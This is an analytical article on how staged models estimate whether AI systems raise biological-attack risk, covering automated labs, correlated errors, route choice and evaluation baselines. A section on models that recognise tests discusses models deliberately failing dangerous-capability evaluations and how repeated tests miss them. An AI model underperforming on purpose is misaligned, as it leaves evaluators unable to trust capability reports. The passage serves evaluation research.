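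AutoDNA, built by scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, turns requests in ordinary language into experiments. In one demonstration, it stored a digital message in DNA and read it back. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Turner (2026) points out that the person making a request may not need expertise, but the system still depends on the experts who built and maintain it. The demonstrations did not involve living cells or measure how much the system would help a novice.

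Better laboratory automation would make benchmark scores matter more. Suppose an AI model raises the success rate for desk work from 40% to 80%, but only 10% of people with a good plan can carry it out. The overall success rate then rises from 4% to 8%. If an automated laboratory could carry out 80% of good plans, the same improvement in desk work would raise the overall rate from 32% to 64%. The rate doubles in both cases, but the gain is 4 percentage points in the first and 32 in the second. A forecast based on novices' manual skill would therefore greatly understate the danger if such a laboratory were available.

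Automation would also add a stage at which the laboratory's operator could refuse the work. AutoDNA tests its instrument instructions in a simulation before using them, which may catch technical mistakes but not misuse. Turner recommends screening proposed experiments separately and testing what people can do with the complete system, with its screening in place.

The risk from fully automated projects remains hypothetical. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reported in October 2026 that there was no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project by itself, obtaining materials or running unsupervised experiments to make a dangerous biological agent.

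### One adviser for the whole project

A person may ask the same model for advice at every stage. If the model is wrong about something, the error may affect several stages, so treating the stages as independent gives the wrong result.

Suppose a project has five stages, and a model gives good advice at each one 80% of the time. If its errors are independent, it gives good advice at all five stages in 33% of projects. But if all the errors fall in the same 20% of projects, it does so in 80%. In that case, multiplying the separate stage scores would understate the danger.

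Shared errors also make it harder to catch mistakes. In the case with independent errors, if a second adviser corrects three-quarters of the bad advice, the chance of good advice at all five stages rises from 33% to 77%. If the user instead asks the same model to check its own work and it corrects only a quarter of its mistakes, the chance rises to just 44%. Treating a model's checks on itself as a second opinion therefore overstates the danger.

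A model from another company may not give an independent opinion either. In RAND's test of AI agents that design DNA, models released before GPT-5 consistently missed the same detail.

Different attackers may share errors too. If 1,000 people relied on a model that always made the same fatal mistake, none would succeed. If the next model didn't make that mistake, 5% of them, or 50 people, might succeed. No number of failures with the old model would have ruled out those successes.

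#### Choosing an easier route

The stages also interact when a good plan makes the later work easier. Suppose a project has an easier route with a 12% chance of success and a harder one with a 2% chance. Without an AI model, half of the people choose each route, and 7% succeed. With a model, 90% choose the easier route, and 11% succeed. If everyone in both groups produces a complete plan, a test that only checks whether plans are complete will show no uplift. Graders could avoid this by estimating how likely each plan is to work.

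A model can also lead people towards a harder route by developing their unworkable ideas, as Claude Mythos Preview did in Anthropic's scenario trial.

Attackers may find it difficult to change routes partway through. Ouagrham-Gormley says in the interview that experience with one biological agent helps little with another, so groups that switch after a failure have to start again. Staged models that let attackers switch routes without losing progress therefore overstate the attackers' chances of success.

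### Models, users and tools keep changing

A trial measures the models and users available at the time. In the Active Site trial, the models changed partway through. Participants got access to GPT-5 and, only four days before the trial ended, to Claude Opus 4.1, so the result provides almost no evidence about Opus 4.1.

Users may improve as well. Hong and colleagues did not let participants study for the tasks, or use their models on them, outside the laboratory sessions. Someone outside a trial would have no such limits and might already have used AI for years.

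Other companies can also build tools that make an existing model more useful. Hong and colleagues mention Biomni Lab, a specialised system that makes fewer errors in analysing DNA sequences and writing laboratory procedures. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI agents in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* and found they could begin to use specialised biological software. This could lower the expertise people need to use such tools, although the researchers did not test how well the agents could design anything with them.

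These changes usually make an old result understate the current danger, and Hong and colleagues advise against treating their own result as a worst-case estimate. Safeguards can make a result overstate the danger, because people using the public versions of the models might get less help than the participants did.

METR (2026) suggests that a trial could run continuously where necessary, recruiting new participants as new models come out. This would provide more recent results, but each model would still need its own group of participants.

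Researchers would also have to decide what to compare each model with. Suppose 5% of people succeed with a search engine, 15% with the AI models already available and 18% with a new model. The new model's uplift is 13 percentage points over a search engine but only 3 over existing AI. If developers always compared a new model with the previous one, five increases of 3 points would each look small but add up to 15 points.

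### Models that recognise a test

In 2026, developers reported in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models, that some models showed signs of recognising that they were being tested. A model that recognises a test might not behave as it would with an ordinary user. This recognition doesn't prove that the model did worse on purpose, but it makes a low score less reassuring.

Running more tests may not help. In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 models were dangerous, and 98% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones passed a test. The table shows what would happen if we added a second test with the same pass rates and errors unrelated to the first test's, and what would happen if five of the dangerous models deliberately failed every test.

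| | Chance that a model is dangerous after failing one test | After failing both tests |
|---|---|---|
| No model fails on purpose | 0.25% | 0.005% |
| Five dangerous models fail on purpose | 0.84% | 0.69% |

The second test makes the remaining risk about 45 times smaller if no model fails on purpose, but it makes little difference if five do, because those five fail both tests.

A model might also help more often when a request looks like a harmless exercise than when it looks real. The test would then overstate how much help an ordinary user would get, but it could still measure the model's ability correctly.

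Testers can make their tasks look more like ordinary use and check whether scores fall when a model shows signs of recognising a test. They can also train the model briefly on similar tasks. If its score rises much more than so little training should allow, the model may have been holding back. Trials with people may be harder for a model to recognise as tests, because participants ask many ordinary questions over several weeks.

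### What a better staged model would need

Despite these problems, an explicit staged model can show where people disagree. Ouagrham-Gormley asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, and he said at first that it would be easy. When she asked him to describe each stage, he kept thinking of further knowledge and equipment they would need, and he eventually concluded that it was not so simple. Former American weapons scientists changed their minds in the same way.

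The lower estimates may still be wrong. Describing the stages may have reminded the scientists of real obstacles, but a long list can also make a project seem harder than it is, especially if nobody asks whether every stage is necessary.

Olvera gives the example of a project with seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success, which has less than a 1% chance of succeeding overall. This assumes one try at each step. With three independent tries at each step, the overall chance would be 39%. Someone who agrees with SecureBio might also question the steps themselves.

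| Assumption, with one try at each step | Overall chance |
|---|---|
| Seven steps at 50% | 0.8% |
| Three basic laboratory steps at 90%, four others at 50% | 4.6% |
| The same, but two of the 50% steps are unnecessary | 18% |

Each row's estimate is more than three times the one above it, and the steps show which assumption caused the increase. Without the steps, readers would know only that one person estimated 0.8% and another 18%.

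Research can then settle some of these disagreements. METR notes that experts had strongly disagreed about how well novices would do without AI, and that the Active Site trial now provides a baseline. Staged models can also help governments decide where to act. *Anticipating Biological Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sets out the steps leading to a deliberate attack and to a laboratory accident, and matches policies to each. Ouagrham-Gormley also wants assessments to cover the whole process, and objects to those that stop after the first stage.

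A better model would have to include different routes and the time each one takes:

chance of success = sum over all routes of (chance of choosing the route × chance of passing all its stages × chance of staying undetected)

Suppose the easier of the two earlier routes takes 12 months, the harder one takes 24, and the chance of detection is 5% a month. If half of the people choose each route, 3.5% succeed undetected. If a model leads 90% to choose the easier route, the figure rises to 5.9%. If the model also shortens that route to nine months, it rises to 6.9%. The model would almost double the chance of succeeding undetected without improving the pass rate at any stage.

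Each number in the formula would also have to be estimated separately for each type of attacker and each version of the AI model, with its tools and safeguards. Stages that a machine could do would need separate rates for people and machines. The formula would need separate rates for each field too. METR suggests that the Active Site result is useful for thinking about other threats because benchmark scores in different fields tend to rise together, but similar scores don't imply similar conversion rates.

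To measure these rates, researchers could have the same people make a harmless product from start to finish, including ordering materials and setting up equipment. They would record how long each stage took and whether failures came from bad advice, poor choices or poor technique. Another group could use an automated laboratory. Researchers would have to repeat the study when new models or tools made the results unreliable.

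Measuring every success rate would be impractical. Two routes with five stages each and three types of attacker would require 30 rates for a single AI model, and testing 50 people for each rate would take 1,500 tests. Most of the rates would have to come from expert judgment, and researchers would do best to measure those that affect the estimate most. In the seven-step example, finding out whether the two disputed steps are necessary could change the estimate fourfold, while raising any one of the 50% steps to 100% could only double it.
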